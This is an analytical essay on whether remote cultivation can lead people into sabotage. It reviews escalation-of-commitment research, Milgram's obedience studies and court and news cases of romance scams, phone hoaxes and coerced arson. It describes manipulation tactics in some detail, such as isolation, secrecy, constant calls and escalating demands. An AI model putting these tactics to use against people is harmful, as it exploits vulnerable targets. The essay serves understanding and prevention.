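Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In the classic experiment, Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive with money for research and development. Some chose which of two company divisions would get $10 million, learned how it had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two. On average, they gave the division they had chosen $13.1 million of the new money if it had done badly and $9.2 million if it had done well. Students who inherited another executive's choice gave that division between $8 million and $9 million, whether it had succeeded or failed. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people who feel responsible for a bad decision try to make it turn out well.

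Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer found similar effects in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked people whether a company should fund an aircraft project when a rival already had a better product. If the company had already spent most of the project's budget, 41 of 48 people would spend the rest to finish it, but only 10 of 60 would spend the same sum if the company had spent nothing so far. They also gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season but not in the second, so the effect of the price wore off within months. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled several decades of research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found that earlier spending and personal responsibility both tend to increase escalation.

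This explains a good deal about why scam victims keep paying. It is much less use for explaining sabotage, because sunk costs favour acts that might rescue the original investment. Suppose that a person has already put in an amount *S*, and that *w* is the weight they give to not writing it off. Let *k* be the degree to which the next act seems to keep the original venture alive, from 0 to 1. If the act has benefit *b* and cost *c*, they go ahead when

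*b* + *wkS* > *c*.

For another deposit into the same trading account, *k* is close to 1, and a large *S* can outweigh a lot of evidence that the account is fake. But *k* is 0 for a fire at a railway depot unrelated to the account, so the earlier losses don't affect the calculation, however large they are.

A cultivator could try to raise *k* by linking the two, for instance by promising that a fire will unfreeze the account, as phone callers have promised fraud victims who then set fires. In a romance, the investment is partly the relationship itself, and a partner who threatens to leave makes any demand look like a way to save it. But the target has to believe the link, and even then it does not reduce *c*, which for arson includes prison and the thought of hurting someone. Staw's students faced nothing comparable, because they were moving imaginary money between two lawful businesses and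 risked only a poor decision.

### Thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, are the closest test of whether people can be led by small steps to cause serious harm. Participants thought they were helping with a study of learning. They were told to give another volunteer, the learner, a shock for every wrong answer, using a machine with 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The learner was an actor and the shocks weren't real. According to Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority*, when participants hesitated, an experimenter in a grey lab coat used up to four set phrases, starting with "Please continue" and ending by telling them they had no choice. In the first version Milgram published (1963), 26 of 40 participants, or 65 percent, continued to 450 volts.

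The procedure resembles the foot-in-the-door technique with thirty requests. The first shock was very mild, and each one after it was only slightly stronger. Anyone who wanted to stop at 195 volts had to explain to themselves why 180 had been acceptable. But Dominic Packer, who compared eight versions in 2008, found that those who disobeyed were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. That step was no larger in volts than the others, but it stood out because the learner had withdrawn consent. This supports the suspicion that a cultivator cannot make every step feel small, because people notice when a step changes the nature of the act.

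In another version, Milgram gave participants the same switches but let them choose the level of each shock. Only one in 40 reached 450 volts. These participants had no particular reason to go higher, so the result doesn't show that small increments are useless, but it does suggest that the person giving instructions had more effect than the increments.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of the 23 versions of Milgram's experiment, leaving out two in which reaching 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 went to 450 volts, or 43.6 percent, though the range across versions is more informative than this average.

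| What was different | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| The participant could hear the learner cry out in the next room (the standard version) | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and had recorded his instructions | 15 of 40 |
| The participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
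| The experimenter left and could be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two other participants, really actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Haslam and colleagues coded 14 features of these versions and found that eight of them independently predicted obedience. People were more likely to go to the end when the experimenter gave explicit directions and did not contradict another experimenter, when they were less directly involved in giving the shock, and when the learner was a stranger and further away. They were less likely to when others refused or the experimenter was absent. Once the analysis allowed for the other features, obedience was also higher under an ordinary participant put in charge than under a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this odd result is an artefact of how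 the features overlap.

Some of these results suggest that people could be led into sabotage, and others that they would resist. Someone who burns an empty vehicle at night neither sees nor hears a victim, which should make the act easier than shocking a screaming man. A person who only drives the car or keeps watch is in a position similar to that of the 37 people who read out questions while someone else pressed the switch. But people who can reach critical equipment often work beside those whom an attack would hurt, and only three in 20 of Milgram's participants went to the end when a friend or relative was in the chair. The result with the two refusing actors suggests that a sceptical friend could also do much to prevent an attack, which may be one reason why people who cultivate others care so much about secrecy.

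### The experimenter leaves the room

In the version most relevant to remote cultivation, the experimenter gave the first instructions in person, then left and gave the rest by telephone. Nine of 40 people (22.5 percent, though often reported as 21 percent) went to 450 volts. With a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 percent. More people obeyed the recorded instructions, but the difference could be due to chance.

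Haslam and colleagues' statistical model gives another estimate of what distance does. It is a logistic regression, in which each feature multiplies the odds of full obedience by a constant. For an absent experimenter the coefficient is −1.14, and

e^−1.14 ≈ 0.32,

so absence cuts the odds by about two thirds. In the standard version the odds were 25 to 15, or 1.67. Multiplied by 0.32, they become 0.53, which corresponds to about 35 percent of people obeying. This is higher than the telephone result alone because the model draws on all four versions in which the experimenter was away.

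Milgram reported in *Some Conditions of Obedience and Disobedience to Authority* (1965) that some of the people instructed by telephone also lied. Several gave weaker shocks than the instructions required and did not mention it, and some assured the experimenter that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. They apparently found it easier to deceive the experimenter than to argue. A handler who relies on messages can be deceived in the same way. Milgram also found that the experimenter could often get people who had refused over the telephone to go further by coming back into the room.

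The difficulty people have with refusing openly may explain much of this. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2025) cites a comparison by Künstler, who sorted the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether participants had to confront the experimenter face to face in order to stop. On average, 55 percent of participants went to the end in the versions that required a confrontation, compared with 11 percent in those that didn't. The versions also differed in other ways, so embarrassment can't explain the whole gap. Still, a target who wants to refuse an online request can leave the message unanswered without anyone watching.

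The 22.5 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many people would commit sabotage for an online friend. Milgram's participants had met the experimenter, had come to a famous university, believed that a scientist was in charge, and risked no punishment for obeying. Without these conditions, compliance would probably be lower. On the other hand, they had known the experimenter for less than an hour, felt no affection for him, and had no threats from him to fear. After months of contact, a cultivator may have the person's affection and something to threaten them with, and refusing could cost the person a relationship they value. The experiment is evidence that distance sharply reduces the power of a bare instruction, but it doesn't show how much of that power a long relationship could restore.

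Milgram's participants also had only seconds between shocks, with no chance to go home and think or to ask a friend, while a target of remote cultivation usually has days. The extra time should help the target reconsider. But the residents in Freedman and Fraser's second experiment were still more compliant after two weeks, and Dillard and colleagues found that delay made no difference to the foot-in-the-door effect.

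### Whether they believed in the shocks

If participants guessed that the learner was safe, Milgram's experiments did not measure willingness to do harm and are a poor guide to deliberate sabotage.

In a questionnaire sent to participants afterwards, Milgram asked whether they had believed the learner was getting painful shocks. About 56 percent answered that they had fully believed it, and another 24 percent thought he probably was. Full belief was more common among those who had disobeyed (62.5 percent) than among those who had obeyed (47.9 percent). These figures imply that full believers were less likely to obey, though about 37 percent of them still went to the end, compared with about 52 percent of people who had any doubt.

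Critics give more weight to the participants who doubted that the learner was in danger. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) reports that researchers who reanalysed an unpublished study from Milgram's archive concluded that defiance and empathy were the dominant reactions. Their work builds on an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded immediately after the sessions, in which most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed. Jarrett's *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (2017) likewise describes evidence that most participants recognised that the danger was not real.

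People who have just learned that they behaved badly have a reason to say they knew it was safe, and the questionnaire has the same weakness. Uzelac and Yang also note that many participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, which is hard to reconcile with calm disbelief. Some may have vaguely assumed that a Yale scientist would not let anyone get hurt. A cultivator could exploit the same trust in the person giving instructions by promising that a building is empty or that the authorities have approved the fire. But the target has to keep believing that promise despite what they can see, and they will see the fire, whereas participants at Yale never saw the learner's injuries.

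Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they entered an "agentic state", seeing themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feeling responsible. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of the synthesis) argue for "engaged followership", in which people continue because they identify with the experimenter and think the science is worthwhile. If they are right, a cultivator would do better to give the target a cause than to give orders. The set phrases fit this idea fairly well. The first three, which sounded like requests, generally worked, but participants refused when told bluntly that they had no choice. Grzyb and Doliński reply that the last phrase may have failed because it broke an explicit promise that participants could leave whenever they liked.

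Two recent results count against engaged followership. In *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025), participants who were told they were taking part in a commercial marketing test obeyed as much as those told the purpose was scientific. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. For each shock, participants were meant to follow a fixed routine of reading the question, judging the answer, announcing the voltage, pressing the switch and giving the correct answer. Nobody who went to 450 volts followed the routine throughout. They broke it in 48.4 percent of their shocks, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, so that he could not answer it. Those who eventually refused broke it in 30.6 percent of the shocks they gave.

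Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the obedient participants were no longer conducting a memory study, and that the experimenter's silence about their lapses was a form of coercion. Panic or forgetfulness could also explain the lapses, since the tapes don't show what anyone was thinking. But if coercion by a silent man in the same room is an important part of the explanation, a remote handler will find it hard to reproduce.

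### Replications up to 150 volts

Ethical rules now prevent psychologists from repeating the full procedure. Burger repeated part of it in 2009, stopping at 150 volts because most of Milgram's participants who continued past that point went on to the end. Uzelac and Yang report that 70 percent of Burger's participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's equivalent version, a difference that chance could explain. Seeing another person refuse made no difference to Burger's participants, whereas seeing two actors refuse did make a difference to Milgram's. In a Polish version that Doliński and colleagues published in 2017, 90 percent of participants pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts.

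Grzyb and Doliński have since tried to create a small bond between the participant and the learner. In one group of 40, participants taught the learner the word pairs before testing him. In another group of 40, they only tested him. Of those who had taught him, 77.5 percent pressed all ten switches, compared with 90 percent of those who had not. That gap could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to urge the first group on more often, and this difference was statistically significant. A few minutes of working together may therefore have made people more reluctant to hurt someone. This matters because targets form bonds with possible victims as well as with cultivators.

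These replications suggest that people today are about as obedient as they were in the 1960s, up to the point where the learner first objects. All the replications kept the experimenter in the room, so the best figure for obedience over the telephone is still Milgram's, in which nine of 40 participants obeyed.

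## What online romances have led people to do

Court records and news reports describe people who acted for someone they thought they knew. These sources are therefore a better guide to what affection can lead people to do than Milgram's experiments, in which strangers gave the orders, but they seldom include anyone who refused.

### Savings

In 2025, people reported losing $929 million to confidence and romance fraud and $8.6 billion to investment fraud, according to the FBI's IC3. Cryptocurrency schemes accounted for $7.2 billion of the investment losses, across 61,559 complaints, or about $117,000 per complaint, according to FBI figures reported by the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026). A romance that ends in a fake investment could be counted in either category, so the figures don't show how much of the money people handed over out of affection.

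The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, collects its own reports and has a higher total for romance scams. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* cites 55,604 complaints to the FTC and more than $1.16 billion in losses in the first nine months of 2025. Hays Post (2026), reprinting an FTC alert, gives the total for the year as "$1.48 million", which must be a misprint for billion.

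Most victims lose far less than these totals suggest. From July to September 2025, the median reported loss was $2,218, but the average was roughly $35,500, with about 11,200 people losing $398 million in total. The average was sixteen times the median because a minority lost very large sums. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how many people would give up everything for an online partner. A cultivator who wanted something more serious than money would presumably look for people like those who lost the most.

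A victim's attachment can apparently survive a good deal of doubt. Fortune (2026) describes Jean, a woman in Ohio who waited in a restaurant for a man called Donnie, although they had never met or even spoken on the phone and part of her knew he wouldn't come. Whatever she gave up for the relationship, however, belonged to her.

### Secrets

Unlike most scam victims, David Slater had access to classified information. After retiring from the US Army as a lieutenant colonel, he worked as a civilian for the Air Force at Strategic Command in Nebraska and attended classified briefings on Russia's war against Ukraine. From about February to April 2022, he passed on some of what he learned to a contact on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine.

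According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, the contact regularly asked for secret information, and Slater sent details about military targets and Russian capabilities. Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025) quotes the contact calling him "my secret informant love!" in one message and asking in another what surprise NATO was preparing for Vladimir Putin. A judge sentenced Slater to 70 months in prison and fined him $25,000. The court documents don't identify the contact or show whether that person worked for Ukraine, Russia or anybody else.

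Neither account mentions a payment or a threat, so affection is the most likely explanation. Slater may also have thought he was helping Ukraine, since the contact claimed to live there and asked about its enemy. The contact openly called him an informant and an agent, and he continued. This is the strongest case of an online romance leading someone with rare access to commit a serious crime, and it took no more than about three months. It also suggests that a career spent working with secrets gives limited protection against this kind of manipulation.

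But Slater only had to type. He didn't have to break anything, and any harm would have happened thousands of miles away to people he never saw. Milgram's participants also obeyed more readily when they couldn't see the victim. The case shows that a person in a trusted post may betray it for an online partner, but not whether they would disable equipment in the same room.

A Ukrainian case comes closer to violence. The SSU reports that a 42-year-old unemployed man in the Dnipropetrovsk region, who was hiding from mobilization, met a woman on a dating site. She told him she lived in Russian-occupied Kakhovka, won his trust and put him in touch with Russia's FSB. The SSU says he then walked around the front-line town of Nikopol collecting information on Ukrainian forces and helped guide shelling and drone strikes. If so, he knew that people might die because of what he sent. The SSU also says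 it detained him before the Russians could carry out a plan to give him a bomb for an attack, so nobody knows whether he would have used it. A man already evading the army may also have had his own reasons to help Russia.

### Other people's money

Shan Hanes was president of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, a Kansas town of about 1,900 people, and a part-time preacher there. The New York Times' *The Cryptocurrency Scam That Turned a Small Town Against Itself* (2025) reports that a woman using the name Bella approached him on social media in December 2022. She claimed her aunt ran a cryptocurrency firm in Australia, and they were soon messaging on WhatsApp, usually several times a day. The accounts describe a business deal between online acquaintances rather than a romance, though the same scammers seem to have urged a man in Minnesota to leave his wife.

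Hanes began with his own savings. NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency ‘pig butchering’ scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison* uses court filings to trace the money he used after that. He took $60,000 from a daughter's college fund, and in early 2023 he stole $40,000 from his church and $10,000 from an investment club. In May he had the bank wire $5,000 to the scammers. Two weeks later he sent $1.5 million, then another $1.5 million the next day, and then $6.7 million within the week. By July he had sent $47.1 million in 11 transfers.

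Hanes's second transfer from the bank was 300 times the size of the first, so the steps in this case were not small. Supporters of the gradual view could still cite it, because it begins with a man's own savings and ends with a ruined bank. The type of act also stayed the same, since each transfer went into what looked like the same venture. The morally important change had come earlier, when Hanes first took money that wasn't his and the sums were still modest.

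The scammers asked Hanes for money, but none of these accounts describes them telling him to steal it. Prosecutors described a pattern in which each payment created a need for another to guarantee or unfreeze the earlier ones. This is a clear example of escalation of commitment, because each theft seemed to protect what he had already put in. Prosecutors blamed greed, while his lawyer stressed how well the scammers ran the scheme. Both could be right, since greed may explain the first investments better than it explains the last transfers.

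Hanes hurt people he had known for decades. Investors in the bank lost about $9 million, some of it retirement savings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Victims of cryptocurrency scam awarded restitution* (2024) reports that the FBI later recovered more than $8 million for them. But Hanes doesn't seem to have thought of the thefts as destroying anything. He asked a neighbour, Brian Mitchell, for a ten-day loan of $12 million, offering him $1 million in return, and he told the court he had believed in the deal until he flew to Australia in January 2024 and found nobody there. It is much harder for an arsonist than for an embezzler to tell himself that he is only borrowing.

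Mitchell told Hanes that it was a scam, but Hanes had the bank wire another $8 million that same day. When a worried employee told Mitchell about the transfers, Mitchell went to a member of the bank's board, and Hanes lost his job within days. A sceptical friend may do more good by telling somebody else than by arguing with the target. According to a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, bank staff had got around the bank's own limits to approve the transfers, and Hanes' standing in the bank and the town probably made them reluctant to question him.

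FDIC OIG's *Former CEO of failed bank sentenced to prison* gives the sentence as 293 months, more than four times Slater's.

### A robbery nobody asked for

On April 19, 2024, Ann Mayers, who was 74 and had no criminal record, used a handgun to rob an Ohio credit union of about $500. She pleaded guilty to aggravated robbery and was sentenced to at least four years in prison (Strozniak, 2024).

Accounts of what led to the robbery differ. Mayers's family told the police that she had sent money to a person she met online, according to Mahoning Matters. Her lawyer told Strozniak that the scammer had claimed to be from US Customs, and that Mayers, a relative and a friend had together lost more than $80,000. Both accounts may be true, since scammers can change roles, but no published account establishes that there was a romance. A few days after the robbery, the police had not confirmed that there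 was a scam, according to CBS News' *74-year-old woman who allegedly robbed Ohio credit union*.

None of the accounts suggests that anyone told Mayers to rob the credit union. She owed money to family and friends and told the police she had acted "out of desperation". The police considered the robbery premeditated because she had taken the licence plate off her car and talked to her sister about robbing a bank. If the lawyer is right, she committed the robbery because of debts the scam had caused.

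Mayers's case supports both sides of the argument about cultivation. It shows that a law-abiding person can threaten strangers with a gun after a fraud has ruined her, so a clean record is weak evidence that someone will refuse. But the scammer didn't choose the crime, probably didn't expect it and gained nothing from it. Mayers also went to the credit union for cash, which she couldn't have got by sabotaging a power line.

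### Nine million dollars for a killing

In 2019 Denali Brehmer, an 18-year-old in Anchorage, Alaska, began an online relationship with Darin Schilmiller, a 21-year-old in Indiana who claimed to be a millionaire. He promised her $9 million for photographs and videos of a killing. According to CBS News' *Alaska woman sentenced to 99 years*, Schilmiller did not name a victim. Brehmer reportedly offered four friends a share of the money. On June 2 the group lured a friend, 19-year-old Cynthia Hoffman, on a hike and killed her.

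Schilmiller and Brehmer were each sentenced to 99 years. The judge called Brehmer's conduct "cold, calculated" and found that she clearly knew what she was doing, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Denali Brehmer Sentenced to 99 years for Murder of Cynthia Hoffman* (2024). Kayden McIntosh, who was 16 and fired the shot, was also to receive money, according to the department's *Kayden McIntosh Sentenced to 70 years for Murder of Cynthia Hoffman* (2025).

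The case shows that a person may knowingly commit murder for someone they have met only online. It also runs against Milgram's finding that few participants would go on hurting a friend or relative. But it is poor evidence for the power of affection, because the promised sum was implausibly large and the friends who joined in did so for a share of it, with no known bond to Schilmiller. The relationship may have mattered mainly because it made the promise believable. CBS News notes that Brehmer committed other crimes at Schilmiller's request after the murder, which could mean that she was attached to him or that she was still waiting to be paid.

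Brehmer also acted with others, like most of the agents in ICCT's data. Schilmiller needed to persuade only her online, and she then carried out the plan with people she saw in person.

### Dating contacts and arson

Arson is more serious than Mayers' robbery and less serious than Hoffman's murder, and the evidence here is much thinner. Published reports describe six people, two boys in Russia and four men in Ukraine, who set or tried to set a fire after meeting a supposed girl or woman online. In none of the six accounts did someone set a fire simply because the romantic contact asked.

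The best-documented case is that of Bogdan Protazanov, a 14-year-old volleyball player from Vyborg, near the Finnish border. Russian Life's *Youth Victimized Twice* (2026), a translation of a report by the Russian outlet Veter, draws on his statement to the police, the court case and interviews with his father and coach. One morning in April 2025, a girl on a dating site started chatting with him and asked for his location. About two hours later, people posing as officials, including FSB officers, began messaging and calling him, and threatened to put his parents in prison for life. They had him transfer 187,000 roubles, most of it his mother's, and then ordered him to set fire to a relay box beside the railway and show it on a video call.

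By then the girl was no longer involved. The boy had known her for a few hours at most, and he said he obeyed because of the threats. His family's case is therefore evidence about fear. The dating site was mainly a way to reach him and get something to frighten him with.

His father says that the boy staged the arson by lighting a small fire near the box and putting it out at once. The father has a motive to say this, but the physical evidence supports him. The railway put the damage at 5,000 roubles, and a specialist testified that the box still worked. If the father is right, the boy deceived the callers much as some of Milgram's participants deceived the experimenter over the telephone, though a video call made this harder for him. A judge still convicted him of terrorism and vandalism and sentenced him to five and a half years. An appeal court upheld the sentence in January 2026.

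A similar case occurred in St Petersburg that summer. The New Times' *In St. Petersburg, a 14-year-old teenager set fire* (2025) relays reports from investigators and the local press that a girl on social media asked a boy for the locations of popular places and then blocked him. A stranger phoned with threats, and the boy set fire to a disused police station. He reportedly confessed, but the account comes from the authorities holding him.

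Affection may have played a larger part in the four Ukrainian cases. The SSU says that a 19-year-old in Kropyvnytskyi met a "girl" on a dating site, and she quickly offered to see him in person. He then received a message that someone had kidnapped her and that he could free her by burning down a district council building. Officers caught him at the door. A 21-year-old in the same city tried to burn a post office after what the SSU calls a similar scheme. The SSU reports that two men in Zaporizhzhia who didn't know each other each heard from a supposed security officer that a woman they had met online was in custody for collaborating with Russia. Each agreed to set a fire in exchange for her release.

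These men apparently believed they were rescuing someone, a motive that can come from affection but not from pay. Still, it would be a stretch to call any of this devotion. The young man in Kropyvnytskyi had not even had a first date, and neither notice describes months of patient attention. A young man might try to rescue a woman he had just met out of chivalry, panic or the hope of a relationship.

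### Claims from two services at war

The four Ukrainian cases rely on the SSU's account, and its notices describe suspects who had not been convicted. The fires and arrests are probably real, since the SSU names the cities and buildings, but the motives are less certain. A suspect facing years in prison has good reason to say he was trying to save a girl, and the SSU has good reason to publicize a story that warns other young men.

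In July 2026 Russia's FSB said it had detained 46 users of a Telegram dating bot, aged 12 to 22, whom Ukrainian intelligence had allegedly recruited for arson, attacks on police officers and moving money. The method it described resembles the one in Vyborg, where a friendly contact was followed by threats from a false official. Meduza's *Russia’s FSB says it detained 46 users of a Telegram dating bot* (2026) finds the evidence poor. The videos that Russian state television released as proof show conversations on a Russian messaging app, not Telegram. David Frenkel, a journalist at the independent outlet Mediazona, told Meduza that at least 160 published court rulings since the invasion mention the bot, but that almost all concern fraud and none deals with recruitment for attacks. Frenkel allows that there may be secret rulings on such recruitment.

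The story was also useful to the authorities, who were bringing terrorism charges against Telegram's founder at the time. *Fraudsters from the FSB* (2025), by the Russian human rights group Memorial, accuses law enforcement agencies of fabricating terrorism and treason cases. The figure of 46 is therefore best left out of any count until some of the cases become public.

Five days before the FSB's announcement, a Ukrainian police chief had accused Russia of using the same bot in nearly the same way. In his version, the false officer tells the target that the woman he met is a saboteur and asks for help catching her handler, who has supposedly barricaded himself in a building that must be burned. Russia and Ukraine may both use this trick, or each may find it a convenient accusation, but the Protazanov case shows that somebody uses it. The trick depends little on love, since in the Ukrainian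 version the target believes he is acting against the woman.

Even in Russia, where several of these stories come from, such cases look rare next to paid ones. Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026) counts at least 240 minors detained over sabotage or terrorist attacks since the full-scale invasion began. Officials attributed 205 of the cases (85 percent) to money and six (2.5 percent) to the influence of scammers. These figures rely on the officials' own account of motives and exclude adults, who may be more likely to form lasting attachments online. Still, there is no sign in them of a large hidden group of young people committing arson for love.

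### The fiancée with the parcel

The reported case closest to a full online courtship ending in an attack involves a woman who did not know she was carrying a bomb. Yuliia Khymeryk, an investigative journalist in Odesa, describes it in The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025). A man claiming to be a Ukrainian soldier began an online relationship with the woman, who was in the Odesa region, and said he wanted to marry her. He asked her to take his grandmother a present in a box that had once held a kettle. The address was a police station, and the bomb in the box killed her and injured three officers.

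The woman did not know she was carrying a bomb. The case rests on one journalist's account, but if that account is accurate, the recruiters deceived her about the parcel even though she already trusted her fiancé enough to run an errand for him. The slow method is supposed to produce that kind of trust. They may have expected her to refuse if she knew. Or they may have seen no reason to find out, because a courier who suspects nothing behaves more naturally and needs no persuading. We cannot tell from her death whether she would have knowingly carried a bomb.

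People who refused are even harder to find, because a refusal doesn't lead to a trial and usually isn't reported in the news. Ukrainian officials say more young people now report suspicious approaches, according to the Irish Times, but they don't say how many of those approaches began with a romance. The closest to a documented case of someone backing out is the small fire in Vyborg, if the boy put it out on purpose, as his father says.

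## Phone callers who talked strangers into arson and assault

The boy in Vyborg obeyed callers posing as officers, and the girl from the dating site had little to do with his obedience. Similar callers, most of whom offered no romance, have got a few hundred people to attack a colleague, a building or a car. These cases are the strongest evidence against a firm limit on what a caller can get people to do, because most of these people seem to have had no wish to hurt anyone before the first call.

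### A policeman on the line

Between 1994 and 2004, someone phoned fast-food restaurants across the United States, claimed to be a police officer and told managers that one of their staff had stolen from a customer. He had them strip-search the employee while he stayed on the line. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals ruling in *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (Acree, 2009). CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer* reports that Dan Jablonski, a former FBI agent investigating for a restaurant chain, found about 70 calls in lawsuits, newspapers and police reports and thought there were more. Detectives attributed at least 70 strip searches in as many as 30 states to the caller, according to WHAS11's *The Vault*. Police charged one man, but a jury acquitted him, so it isn't certain that one person made all the calls.

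The best-documented call came in April 2004. At a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, assistant manager Donna Summers held an 18-year-old colleague in an office for more than three hours. The caller had the young woman give up her belongings and then, gradually, her clothes. When Summers needed to return to the counter, the caller asked for someone else to keep watch. A cook, Jason Bradley, listened to the caller, told Summers the situation was unacceptable and went back to work. The caller then asked for Summers's fiancé, Walter Nix, who obeyed him for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted the young woman. The call ended only after Thomas Simms, a maintenance worker, refused to take part. ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006) reports that Summers then phoned her own manager, who the caller had claimed was on another line, and learned that the manager had been asleep.

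Of the four people who took the phone, two obeyed the caller and two, Bradley and Simms, refused. Bradley told nobody who could have stopped the search, so the refusal barely delayed the caller. The search ended when Summers and other employees acted on Simms's refusal.

Milgram's participants obeyed less often when the orders came by telephone, and less often when they had to touch the learner, yet Summers and Nix obeyed a caller in another state with the victim in front of them. But the caller, unlike Milgram, could try one restaurant after another until someone believed him, and the investigators' files probably consist mostly of calls that worked.

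Nobody seems to have counted the managers who hung up on the caller. In October 2003 he reached at least three Applebee's restaurants around Salt Lake City. Staff at one made a waitress undress after he threatened them with arrest, while staff at the other two dismissed him, according to Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip-search prank* (2003). Three restaurants are too few to give a success rate, and some successes probably went unrecorded because embarrassed restaurant officials often kept quiet about them.

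The managers who obeyed the calls do not seem to have been unusually gullible. Milford Prewitt, an editor at a restaurant trade newspaper, told CBS News that unit managers were normally the most cautious people in the business. The expert witnesses in the McDonald's case agreed that the hoaxes worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. Ignorance also mattered. The company's training manual warned that real police would never ask for such a search, but none of the Mount Washington employees ABC News interviewed remembered seeing the warning. Acree found that the evidence supported the view that proper training would have kept the hoax from succeeding again.

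### Two waves of fires

Since 2022, phone scammers in Russia have used the same pretence first to take people's savings and then to get them to set fires. Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025) counts 187 such attacks on military enlistment offices, banks, cars and other targets since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. There were six in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. Over the same three years, arson attacks in protest at the war fell from 71 to 21 and then to one. Mediazona separately counts at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the March 2024 presidential election. People poured dye into ballot boxes, set fire to voting booths or let off fireworks.

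The attack dates give some indication of the missing denominator. Sixty-five of the 2024 attacks fell between December 13 and 27, and at least 37 of the 2023 attacks fell between July 29 and August 3. Those 21 days account for at least 102 of the 187 attacks, or nearly five a day. The other 835 or so days between the first known case, in late August 2022, and the end of 2024 had about 85 attacks, or one every ten days.

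The callers must have asked many more people, or pressed them much harder, in the fortnight before New Year, because a change in how readily Russians obeyed would not explain a fiftyfold rise in attacks. The polling-station attacks support this, since all of them took place on the three days of voting. Reporters may have looked harder for cases during the waves, but that could hardly explain such a large rise. For most of the period, the number of fires seems to have depended more on how often callers wanted one than on how often people refused.

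Official figures for the second wave are similar. The Interior Ministry recorded 55 crimes, including attempts, between December 18 and 26, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Police Arrest 44 Amid Wave of Arson Attacks* (2024). The motives are less certain. The Moscow Times' *Wave of Attempted Arson Attacks Hits Russia* cites a law enforcement source who told the state news agency TASS that fraudsters had offered people money for the attacks. This could describe a promise to return stolen savings, but some of the 187 may have been paid recruits. In one of the polling-station cases, a woman learned on WhatsApp that she could earn 30,000 roubles, according to the verdict, which doesn't mention scammers.

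No national count for 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published. In February 2025, Vladimir Putin ordered officials to find ways to block criminal calls from Ukraine and other "unfriendly" countries (The Moscow Times, 2025). The order did not end the attacks. In September 2026, Псковское агентство информации, a news agency in north-western Russia, reported in *Телефонные мошенники хотят сделать своих жертв террористами* that phone scammers were increasingly trying to draw people into sabotage and terrorism after taking their money.

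It is still unclear who decides that a fraud victim should set a fire. Call centres in Ukraine have defrauded Russians for years, and some have advertised for staff who hate Russia. Russian prosecutors say that organizations linked to Kyiv finance the scammers, while the Ukrainian authorities distance themselves from the calls. Unlike ordinary recruiters, who lose a little on each stranger who refuses, these callers have usually taken the target's savings before they mention a fire, so the fraud pays for the time they spend building trust.

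### From a "safe account" to an enlistment office

Mediazona's reporters read 45 published verdicts, 24 of which retell the defendant's testimony in detail. The stories follow much the same sequence. A caller claiming to be from a bank, the police or the FSB says that the target's money is in danger. The target moves it to a "safe" account, and often takes out loans and sends that money too. By then the target sees the caller as a rescuer and believes they are working together against thieves. The caller then says that the thieves are in a particular building, that the security services are about to arrest them, and that a fire there would help.

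Olga Morozova, a 77-year-old in Kaluga, got her first call in early June 2023. She sent 300,000 roubles, then another 500,000 from her husband's savings. On July 31 she set fire to a window of an enlistment office, and a court later gave her a one-year suspended sentence. Zhumagul Kurbanova, who was 66, went through the same sequence in St Petersburg that summer and was sentenced to ten years. The callers told her helping was her duty as a citizen, promised a state reward of 50,000 roubles and threatened her with a debt of a million roubles if she refused.

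Throughout the testimony, callers isolated their targets and kept contacting them. They told people not to discuss the matter with anyone, and sometimes had them sign what looked like a secrecy agreement with the state. Several callers usually worked on one person. An 82-year-old in Perm spoke to callers at least 155 times in nine days. Galina Ivanova, 76, received "hundreds of calls" in the month before she set fire to a van, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years*. Just before the act, contact became continuous, and callers often asked the target to keep the phone's camera on.

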